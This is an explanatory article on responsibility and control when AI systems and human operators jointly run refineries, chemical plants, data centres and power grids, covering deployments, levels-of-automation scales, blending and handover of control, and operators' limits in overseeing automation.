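# Responsibility for physical systems controlled jointly by AI and human operators

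## What does it mean for an AI and an operator to share control of a plant or a grid?

Artificial intelligence now makes some of the minute-by-minute decisions in oil refineries, chemical plants, power stations and data centres, and it advises the people who run power grids. Human operators still staff the control rooms. An AI and an operator share control of such a system when decisions by both affect what happens to it. If the system causes harm, several parties may have helped control it: the operator on shift, the company that employs the operator, the firm that made the AI, and the engineers who set the limits on what the AI could do. Which of them should answer for the harm depends partly on how the equipment divides the work and partly on what "answer for" means.

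### The control loop and the control room

Industrial control works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature partway up a tower. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, usually a valve or a motor, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats.

The most common controller is the PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative). If e(t) is the gap between setpoint and measurement at time t, the controller's output is

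u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. The formula does not learn, and anyone with the readings can work out afterwards why a valve moved.

A refinery has hundreds or thousands of these loops. A network of computers called a distributed control system (DCS) runs them, and operators in the control room read the screens, respond to alarms and change setpoints. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model of the process to move several setpoints together. AI is usually added at this upper level, though some of the systems described below move valves directly.

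Grids work on the same principle over a much larger area. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, and the frequency of the alternating current (50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country) shows whether it does. Automatic equipment makes the small corrections. Dispatchers in a control room decide which power stations run, how to route power around a line under repair, and what to do after a fault.

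Plants also have a safety shutdown system that is separate from both the operator and any AI, with its own sensors, logic and often valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the system cuts off heat and feed, whatever the operator or the AI has commanded. On a grid, protective relays similarly open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second. This equipment is the main reason a bad decision in a control room seldom ends in an explosion. But it covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and plenty of harm happens without crossing its limits, such as spoiled product, wasted fuel, worn equipment and gas sent to the flare. Shutdowns are also expensive, and restarting a plant is one of the more dangerous things its staff do.

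### A distillation column with an AI and an operator

An AI and an operator might share control of a distillation column, the tall refinery tower that separates crude oil into fractions by boiling point. Once a minute, the AI reads the sensors and sends new setpoints for the column's temperatures and flows to PID controllers, which move the valves. Engineers have limited the AI to a fixed range for each setpoint, such as 350 to 365 °C for the temperature of the incoming oil. The operator watches this column along with several other units and can switch the AI off, after which the PID controllers hold the last setpoints until the operator changes them. The safety shutdown system is a backup to the AI, the controllers and the operator.

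In a twelve-hour shift, the AI makes 720 rounds of decisions about the column, while the operator may make none. The engineers who chose the ranges may have left the company years ago, but those ranges still limit the harm the AI can do. The AI's developers chose what it optimises, which determines how it trades fuel use against yield.

A refinery in Japan comes close to this. ENEOS (2024), the country's largest oil company, announced with the AI developer Preferred Networks that an AI had been running a crude distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously since January 2024. The unit has 930 sensors and 24 key operating factors. The AI adjusts 13 valves at once, including during the difficult switch from one crude oil to another, and the companies reported that the unit ran more steadily and efficiently than under manual control. In *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence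 (AI)*, ENEOS gives the shrinking number of experienced operators as a reason for building the system.

### Shared, supervisory and mixed-initiative control

Shared control is the broad term for any arrangement in which a person and a machine jointly determine the actions taken on a system. It covers arrangements in which the AI only advises. If the AI at the column displayed recommended setpoints and the operator typed them in, the two would share control, because the AI's suggestion would influence what the operator typed.

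In supervisory control, the machine acts while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. The distillation column normally runs this way. The operator's main tool is the override, an action that stops, reverses or replaces the AI's decision.

Mixed-initiative control lets either party start an action or take over a task. For example, the AI could also hand the column back when its readings looked unfamiliar, or the operator could take charge of the temperatures while the AI kept controlling the flows. Neither would then have a fixed role as actor or watcher, and at each handover of control, both might assume that the other was in charge.

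A plant can move between these arrangements within an hour, so a label on the design documents does not establish who was in control at a given moment. Engineers have devised numbered scales of automation to describe the steps more finely. Formal control, the authority a person has on paper, also differs from actual control, the influence that person has in practice given the time, information and skill available. The off switch gives the column's operator formal control over all 720 rounds, but actual control depends on whether the operator would notice a bad one, understand it, and reach the switch in time.

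### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a level sensor at the bottom of the column has drifted and reads low. The AI responds by cutting the outflow in small steps, one a minute, each within the range the engineers set. Liquid fills the column, hydrocarbons escape through a relief valve and ignite, and the fire burns a contractor. The operator is busy with an alarm on another unit. A maintenance manager has known about the sensor for six weeks and has put off the repair to save money.

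*Role responsibility* means the duties attached to a job. The operator has it here because the job included watching the column, even if no operator could have caught the fault in time. *Causal responsibility* is the contribution that a person or machine made to the outcome. The AI, the manager's delay and the engineers' choice of range all contributed, while the operator at most failed to intervene. *Legal liability* is the obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It would probably fall first on the employer, since many legal systems make companies answer for what their staff do at work. The employer might then try to recover some of the money from the AI's maker. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and the manager who knew about the sensor seems the most fitting.

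So "the operator was responsible" may be true in the first sense and false in the other three. If an accident report or newspaper doesn't specify the sense, it can go from saying that the operator had a duty to implying that the operator caused the accident, and then that the operator was at fault. If there were no manager in the story, and nobody knew that the sensor had drifted or foresaw how the AI would respond, the first three kinds of responsibility could still be assigned, but it would be hard to name anyone who deserved blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps occur.

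### AI that runs process equipment directly

One of the best-documented cases is at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an AI controller runs a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The controller uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the controller, said it was the first of its kind in the world to be officially adopted for direct control of a plant.

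Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. PID and advanced process control had not fully solved that problem. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the AI on it, and retrained the AI whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI then took direct control within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could stop the AI.

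In early 2022 the AI ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification, which also meant that operators had no occasion to practise taking over. Over the following year it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, and it has now been in service for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". These results come from the plant's own manager, speaking at a Yokogawa conference, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Even if accurate, they describe only smooth running, so they offer little guidance on who would answer for a failure.

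In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling Google's data centres, and staff carried out the recommendations. The staff found this too laborious. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the operators asked whether the savings were possible without the manual work. The next version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI took in readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discarded any action in which its confidence was low. Software checked the chosen actions against safety constraints that the operators had written, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the site would fall back on its conventional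 rules.

Energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Some of the AI's methods pleasantly surprised the operators, such as making unusually cold water in winter to save energy. The operators still set the boundaries, but the AI chose each action within them, including some the operators had not thought of.

Newer installations cover more equipment. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would still apply. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and solvent and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually significantly less, although a detailed evaluation was still under way.

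The AIs at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres steer normal operation, while Experion Cognition, from the American automation company Honeywell, deals with abnormal situations, which plants have traditionally kept people in the control room to handle. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*, it makes recommendations and takes automated decisions on the operator's behalf, and in pilots it predicted trouble an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. Honeywell tested it at the petrochemical company Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. The trial ran in live production, but *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026) describes the gains, including up to 20% more efficiency, as potential. Honeywell expects the product to let less experienced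 staff run plants as veterans would, and to widen each operator's scope of responsibilities. If so, operators would take on more role responsibility while making a smaller share of the decisions.

Power stations use a narrower version. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* adjusts gas turbines in a closed loop, so the AI's decisions reach the machine without passing through a person. The company advertises about 10% lower emissions of nitrogen oxides. A Siemens Energy executive wrote in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* that the technique was first used at a power station in Dubai.

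### AI that advises grid operators

Grid operators have been more cautious, and their tasks differ greatly in how much harm a mistake can do. A dispatcher can correct for a poor forecast of electricity demand. A switching order lists, step by step, the breakers and switches a crew must open or close, for example before working on a line. An error in it can send current into a line that someone is holding.

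Generative AI, the kind that produces text, has recently come into use in grid control rooms. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, began piloting it in 2025 for outage management, the planning and tracking of equipment that is out of service. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) calls this the first deployment of AI by a US grid operator. Grid operators already used AI for forecasting, so the claim could be true only of generative AI. The developers trained the system on past outages and operating procedures. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, they say it is meant to make control room work smoother and involves no real prediction.

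Other recent tools also leave the action to a person. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations in real time. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, offers a language-model tool that ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. EPRI (2026) lists faster decisions among the tool's benefits. Such a tool does not operate breakers, but it does influence which alarm the operator looks at first, which may matter a good deal during a storm.

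Hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025, a dispatcher in the Chinese city of Jiaxing handled a tripped power line with help from what China Daily (2025) calls a "virtual chief dispatcher". Despite the title, the system's role is to help the human dispatcher make decisions. An interviewee told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, that the grid uses AI mostly to assist because it puts reliability first and Chinese law cannot yet assign responsibility for the tools' errors.

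AI already acts directly on the grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), reports that operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. The paper suggests that actions with serious consequences may need fallback and manual modes, while customers' energy reports can be automated far more.

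Savings and government funding are encouraging the adoption of AI. Two American utilities, NextEra and Santee Cooper, have reported savings of $20 million from AI that optimises dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). The US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

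These announcements show new kinds of use, but not how common they are. In October 2026, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that the main applications were still forecasting and deciding which equipment to repair first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. After an accident, such a utility would struggle to establish even causal responsibility.

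## How can the degree of AI control be defined?

The degree of AI control is how far the AI, rather than a person, determines what happens to the physical system. Investigators need a way to describe it before they can work out an AI's part in an accident. Researchers and regulators have mostly defined it by sorting systems into levels according to who decides and who acts. Control engineers write the division of control between the AI and the person into the formula or rule that produces each command.

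### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They described ten ways of dividing the work, ranging from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Their table ran to three pages. The condensed version that later authors usually print is easy to apply to the distillation column:

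| Level | Division of work | At the distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The operator works out and types every setpoint |
| 2 | The computer lists the options | The AI displays all workable sets of setpoints |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The AI displays the best three |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The AI displays one set, which the operator may type in |
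| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The AI sends the setpoints after 30 seconds |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | Each change appears on the operator's screen |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked | The changes go into a log that the operator can open |
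| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The screen shows only the changes that the AI rates as important |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts regardless of the person | The operator has no way to stop the AI |

In normal operation the column is at level 7, or level 8 if the operator has to open a log to see the new setpoints. The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi was at level 4 during the six months when the AI made recommendations, and moved to about level 7 when the AI took direct control.

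Up to level 6, the steps mostly take some of the decision away from the person. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in the information the operator receives. A move from 7 to 8 gives the AI no new power over the column, though it may well determine whether the operator notices a mistake. The scale also does not account for the range of 350 to 365 °C that the engineers set. An AI that may change the temperature by only one degree and an AI that may choose any temperature could both be at level 7.

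### Four stages, rated separately

A single level of automation also does not show which part of the work the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

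At the column, all four ratings are high because machines do everything from reading the sensors to moving the valves. If the AI only advised, the rating for carrying out the action would drop, because the operator would type in the setpoints. The ratings for acquiring and analysing information would stay the same, so an operator who approved a recommendation might be relying on the same drifted level sensor that had given the AI a wrong reading.

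Suppose engineers score each stage from 0 for manual to 1 for automatic. In one plant, software collects the readings and diagnoses the column's condition, and the operator chooses and enters the setpoints. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In a second plant, the operator reads the gauges on the vessel and enters a diagnosis, and software chooses and applies the setpoints. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so both plants average 0.5. A faulty electronic sensor in the first plant could lead the operator to choose the wrong setpoints in good faith. The operator in the second plant would read the true level off the gauge but would have no say in the response.

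Some experimental evidence supports keeping the stages apart. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes tests of several divisions of labour in a control task that changed over time. The effects depended on which function the computer performed. However, the task was experimental, and some researchers who study control rooms doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex plants. They report a mismatch between the models' predictions and their own observations.

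A single level is still useful for deciding which systems to inspect first. A manager with forty systems needs something shorter than four ratings for each, and a jump from level 4 to level 7 is a good reason to inspect a system.

Another objection is that a scale from manual to automatic implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. At the column, the AI could make all the minute-by-minute adjustments while the operator chose how to trade fuel against yield, and the operator might then have more influence over the fuel bill than when typing in setpoints. The objection seems right about goals. But for a single valve at a given minute, one command has to prevail, and the scale describes that choice fairly well.

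### How grid and nuclear regulators classify AI

Regulators have used fewer categories. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, distinguishes three modes. In decision support, the AI informs or advises a person who acts. In co-pilot mode, it works alongside the operator. In active control, the AI itself acts on the grid. "Co-pilot" is the least precise of these terms. An aircraft's co-pilot sometimes flies and sometimes assists, and the two pilots announce each change of role aloud, but a control room that uses the term does not necessarily have such a procedure.

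The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, set out five "notional" levels of AI involvement in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI assists people in ways that would not affect the safety, security or control of the plant. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At level 3, the AI decides and acts under human oversight, and at level 4, it decides and acts without relying on people. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

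These levels depend on both who decides and how much is at stake. AI that processed invoices would fit best at level 1 even if staff were barely involved, because it could not affect the reactor. That may suit a regulator concerned mainly with the reactor, but it makes the level a poor measure of how much control the AI has.

The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automatic system follows rules written in advance, such as shutting down a reactor when a reading passes a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By this test, the column's safety shutdown system is automatic, although it overrides all other control, and the AI is autonomous within its ranges. A plant can therefore be highly automated without any AI control, as many were decades ago. The NRC released a newer plan in September 2025, which covers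 how the agency will meet federal requirements for its own use of AI.

The schemes line up roughly as follows for five ways of running the column, if the nuclear levels are stretched to cover a refinery:

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | NERC | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator types in the AI's recommendation | 4 | Decision support | 2 |
| The operator approves each change with a click | 5 | Co-pilot | 2 |
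| The AI acts unless the operator vetoes within 30 seconds | 6 | Co-pilot or active control | 3 |
| The AI acts and the operator can switch it off | 7 to 9 | Active control | 3 |
| The AI acts and nobody can intervene | 10 | Active control | 4 |

The arrangement with a veto is hard to classify. On a quiet night, 30 seconds may be ample time for an operator to read a change and stop it. During an alarm on another unit, the operator may have no real chance to do so, and the arrangement then works like the one below it in the table.

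### What counts as shared control

Engineers have a narrower use of "shared control" than the broad one, which includes advice. Sheridan and Verplank reserved *sharing* for cases in which the person and the computer are active at the same time, and used *trading* for cases in which they take turns. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, built on that distinction. In their definition, a person and a robot share control when they act together, in the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. ("Robot" here means any machine with some autonomy that acts physically on the world.)

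The definition excludes traded control, because one party is out of the loop while the other acts. It also excludes warning systems and decision support, which help a person to perceive but do not act. The distillation column in normal running would therefore not count as shared control, nor would a column where the AI only made recommendations. *Special issue on shared and cooperative control* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) describes a wider range of arrangements, in which the person and the machine may act at the same time or alternate, in different proportions. "Shared control" in an accident report could thus mean that both parties were steering together or that one was doing something else while the other steered.

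Abbink and colleagues also divide a task into four levels, which they illustrate with driving. The *strategic* level is the choice of route, the *tactical* level is a decision such as whether to change lanes, the *operational* level is keeping a set distance from the car ahead, and the *execution* level is the movement of muscles or motors. People and machines can share, trade or separately hold control at each level.

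At a refinery, planners choose which crude oils to buy (strategic), a shift supervisor decides when to switch from one to the next (tactical), the AI sets temperatures and flows (operational), and PID controllers move the valves (execution). The AI has nearly all the control at the operational level and none at the tactical level. If the planners buy an oil that the distillation column handles badly, their choice may affect the week's events more than the AI or the operator does, and a scale that compares only those two leaves out the planners' influence.

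### Blending two commands

When both parties act at once, a computer can mix their commands by a formula:

u = a · u_human + (1 − a) · u_AI

Here u is the command sent to the equipment, u_human is the operator's command, u_AI is the AI's command, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The operator has sole control when a = 1, and the AI has sole control when a = 0. The value 1 − a seems to be a suitable definition of the degree of AI control because it is a single number with an exact meaning.

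Suppose the operator sets the temperature of the incoming oil at 352 °C, the AI sets it at 362 °C, and a = 0.3. The command is

0.3 × 352 + 0.7 × 362 = 359 °C

If the operator lowers the request by one degree and the AI does not respond, the command falls by 0.3 degrees. To bring the temperature down to 352 °C, the operator would have to request about 329 °C, a temperature nobody would otherwise choose.

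The operator's real influence may be smaller still. If the AI measures the blended result and corrects for it, it will raise its own command to bring the temperature back to 362 °C. This would take a command of 366.3 °C, but the engineers limited the AI to 365 °C, so the blend comes to 361.1 °C. The operator's ten-degree objection therefore moves the temperature by only 0.9 °C. The operator's weight is still 0.3, but the engineers' limit has protected the operator's influence more than the weight has.

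Abbink and colleagues point out that mixing inputs in this way leaves final authority with the machine. They think it may work where the automation is always reliable, but expect trouble when a person wants to overrule it. Mixing also hides what the machine is doing unless the designers add feedback. For cars, they prefer to let the driver and the computer both push on the steering wheel, so that each can sense the other's force and the driver can push harder to overrule the computer. A control room where operators type numbers has no obvious equivalent, although a screen could show the operator's and the machine's inputs beside the blended command. They review only driving, surgery, brain–machine interfaces and learning, so their conclusions apply to refineries and power grids only by analogy.

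Some decisions cannot be averaged. A circuit breaker is open or closed, and a column takes its feed from one tank or another. Even when commands are continuous, their average can be worse than either one. If a driver swerves left around an obstacle while the car steers right, averaging the two commands keeps the car heading straight for it.

### Switching control and handing it over

The usual alternative is switching, in which a is always either 0 or 1. The off switch at the column works this way. A plant could then define the degree of AI control as the share of time the AI is in charge. If the operator takes over for 20 minutes of a twelve-hour shift, the AI controls the column for 97% of the shift. But those 20 minutes might include the hardest part of the shift, the change from one crude oil to another, and the percentage would not show that.

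Critics of numbered levels also point out that the division of control can change quickly. During one change of crude, the column might go from level 7 to level 4, down to level 1 and back up again. A reasonable reply is to assign levels to particular tasks under particular conditions, instead of to the whole plant. Bottom outflow might be at level 7 in steady running and level 5 during a change of crude. This works as long as somebody can tell which conditions hold, and a record of each change lets people check afterwards.

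According to Abbink and colleagues, trading control can be the better choice when the operator will have enough time to resume control. The operator can then safely attend to other things. Trading control depends on the machine identifying every situation that needs a person and giving notice in time. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, can fail to detect that car on a sharp bend and tracks it less reliably in bad weather. The column's AI has the same weakness. If a level sensor drifted, the AI's readings could all look normal, so nothing would trigger a handover.

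The handover can go wrong in two ways. If the operator and the AI each leave the column to the other, nobody controls it, and if both act, they may send conflicting commands to the same valve. Designers of an experimental automated car addressed the first problem with an interlock that kept the car in control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel. If the driver did not respond in time, the car came to a safe stop.

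Mixed-initiative control needs rules for who may start a handover, who may refuse one and who may take a task back. For the column, they might read like this:

- The operator may take back any setpoint at any time, and the AI cannot refuse.
- The AI may request a handover when its readings fall outside the range of its training data. It keeps control until the operator acknowledges the request.
- If the operator does not acknowledge within three minutes, the control system reduces the feed and brings the column to a steady, low-output state.
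- The AI may offer to resume control, but the operator has to accept.

These rules give the AI considerable authority to control the column but little authority to change who controls it.

Many designers would insist that the human must always have final authority. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether this is correct depends on the context, and examines cases in which the machine itself initiates the transfer of authority. Industrial plants have long used safety shutdown systems that act without waiting for the operator's consent. Giving the same power to a system that learned its behaviour from data is a newer prospect, and such a system is much harder to check in advance than a fixed pressure limit.

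### Formal control and actual control

All of these definitions can describe formal control correctly but actual control incorrectly. In the blending formula, for example, a = 1 means that only the operator's command reaches the column. But if the operator copies the AI's recommended 362 °C every time, the AI determines the temperature even though its formal share is zero.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives three reasons why people may have less influence than their duties imply. They may lack the authority to act, or have it but be unable to use it well because the system is opaque. They may also have the authority to override any decision and still have little effect on the probability of each outcome, because of random features of the machine or its surroundings. For example, if the column's AI were right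 in all but a handful of rounds, and the exceptions looked like the rest, even a careful operator would rarely change the result. The paper uses information theory to measure this influence.

Formal rules still matter because a plant needs something in writing before a shift begins, and nobody can predict how attentive an operator will be at 4 a.m. The rules also establish role responsibility. Problems arise when a plant assigns duties based on the formal rules without checking whether anyone could carry them out.

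Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. Research on automated vehicles has produced a simple rule for keeping the first three in proportion:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

*Ability* here includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. *Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and *responsibility* is what someone must answer for. People should not be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, and no person or machine should have authority over more than they are able to handle. *Control* is what each does with that authority and ability. Whoever had more control should bear more responsibility, and the people behind a machine should bear its share.

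Suppose the column's operator can properly check 60 of the AI's 720 rounds in a shift. The off switch gives the operator authority over all 720. If the employer also holds the operator responsible for all 720, the operator must answer for twelve times as many rounds as they can check. To reduce this mismatch, the employer could give the operator fewer units to watch, install an independent level alarm, or state in writing that the engineers answer for changes within the ranges they chose. The AI's authority should not exceed its ability either. If its developers trained it only on light crude oils, it should not have authority over the column when a heavy one arrives.

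Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In the experimental car, the computer could brake in an emergency because the driver would be too slow, yet the driver kept the power to override it. The designers knew that this gave the driver more authority than ability, but they accepted it because the law required that drivers always be able to override.

Applying the inequality requires putting ability, authority and responsibility on a common scale, which in practice is guesswork. The inequality is more useful for catching large mismatches, such as the operator's twelve-to-one ratio, than for dividing blame.

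### A control profile for the column

A plant could avoid most of these problems by writing down a short profile for each function, instead of one level for the whole system. For the column it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Function | Authority to act | Limits | Time to object | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of incoming oil | The AI acts alone; the operator can override | 350 to 365 °C, and at most 1 °C a minute | None beforehand; 20 minutes before product is spoiled | Process engineer, with a second signature |
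| Outflow at the bottom | The AI acts alone up to its limit, then needs approval | A total change of 10% in any hour | None beforehand; 40 minutes before the column overfills | Process engineer, with a second signature |
| Change of crude oil | The AI proposes; the operator approves | Only oils covered by the AI's training | No deadline, since nothing happens without approval | Operations manager |
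| Return of control to the AI | Either may propose; the operator decides | All key sensors working, with no overdue repairs | No deadline | Operations manager |
| Safety shutdown | The independent system acts alone | Fixed pressure and level limits | None | Safety engineers, after a formal review |

In the fire described earlier, the AI would have reached the limit on total change after ten minutes if each of its cuts to the outflow was 1%, and would have needed the operator's approval to continue. The operator might have approved, but would at least have had a reason to look at the column. The condition about overdue repairs would have revealed the maintenance manager's delay as soon as anyone tried to return control of the column to the AI.

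"Time to object" should end when harm becomes unavoidable, and the plant should compare it with the time an operator needs to respond. Suppose an operator checks the column every 30 minutes, takes 10 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 to correct it. The response could take up to 45 minutes, but the column overfills in 40. The operator has formal control over the outflow but cannot be relied on to use it in time, so the plant needs an earlier alarm or a tighter limit.

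Limits also differ in where they come from. A speaker session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 proposed that AI redefines "operational boundaries" in nuclear plants. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks what those boundaries are and whether the same questions apply to all of them. At the column, the 365 °C ceiling might protect product quality, the list of permitted oils reflects what the AI has learned, and the pressure limit prevents an explosion. It makes sense for different people to be in charge of each limit.

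The last column of the profile covers changes to the AI's limits, which the numbered levels leave out. If a shift supervisor raised the ceiling from 365 to 370 °C to meet a production target, the AI would still be at level 7, but its permitted temperature range would be five degrees wider.

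## Can an operator who watches or approves an AI's decisions stop a bad one?

An operator can sometimes stop a bad decision, but needs a sign that something is wrong, information unaffected by the same fault, enough time to respond, recent practice, and the authority to step in. If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. In the distillation column fire, the operator had full authority to switch off the AI. But the AI's small cuts to the outflow set off no alarm, and the level display relied on the drifted sensor. Even an operator who looked at the screen would have seen a low reading and an AI responding sensibly to it.

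An operator's authority to stop the AI can also be weaker in practice than it is formally. Switching off the AI costs money, and an operator who does so over a fault that turns out not to exist may have to explain the decision to a manager. After this happens once or twice, most people would probably wait for stronger evidence before switching it off again, which leaves less time to act.

### A time budget for the column

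The operator's margin is the time left over after responding to a fault:

margin = time until the column overfills − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

In the earlier example, the column overfills after 40 minutes, diagnosis takes 10 minutes and correction takes 5, so the operator has 25 minutes to notice. The margin depends heavily on circumstances, as these invented figures show (all in minutes):

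| Situation | Notice | Diagnose | Act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check, average luck | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Routine check, worst luck | 30 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Average luck, but a colleague has to walk out and open a valve by hand | 15 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| An alarm on a separate level sensor | 12 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| The same alarm, while another unit occupies the operator for 15 minutes | 27 | 10 | 5 | −2 |

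If the operator checks the column every 30 minutes and the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, a check will fall within 25 minutes of its start in 83% of cases (25/30). But the operator also has to recognise the fault. If the operator believes the false level reading half the time, the chance of a timely response drops to about 42%. Checking every 10 minutes would give the operator two or three chances, but an operator who believes the false reading once will probably believe it again.

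Switching off the AI gives the operator less extra time than it seems to. The PID controllers hold the last setpoints, so the outflow stays at its reduced rate and the column keeps filling, though more slowly than if the AI had kept reducing the outflow. The operator still has to work out what went wrong and reopen the outflow.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate. Those parts include taking over when the automation fails, which tends to be harder and require more skill than routine control, even though the operator is out of practice.

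Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller compensates for a leak or a sticking valve, so the readings stay normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the operator may have little time to respond.

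Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over. Operators who once ran a plant by hand keep some of that skill after automation, but Bainbridge worried that their successors would never acquire it. New operators at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, for example, will learn the job with the AI already running the crude unit.

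*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, reports an experiment on what happens when people have to take over from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions for a car using an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The experiment compared five arrangements: no help, advice only, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

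People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after the failure and had poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what it implied. They could perceive the basic facts about as well as people who had worked manually, but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively following someone else's solution. Choosing a route is very different from running a refinery, and the main harm they found was delay. But for the column's operator, a few extra minutes of diagnosis would use up much of the margin.

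### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some participants also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event visible on the gauges, these participants missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, participants followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases.

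These participants had independent information in front of them but did not use it. A second level sensor at the column would therefore help much less if its reading appeared on a screen the operator seldom opened.

Plants may still have reason to give operators advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on time-critical medical emergencies in which health care providers made more correct decisions with both information and a recommendation from an AI than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either.

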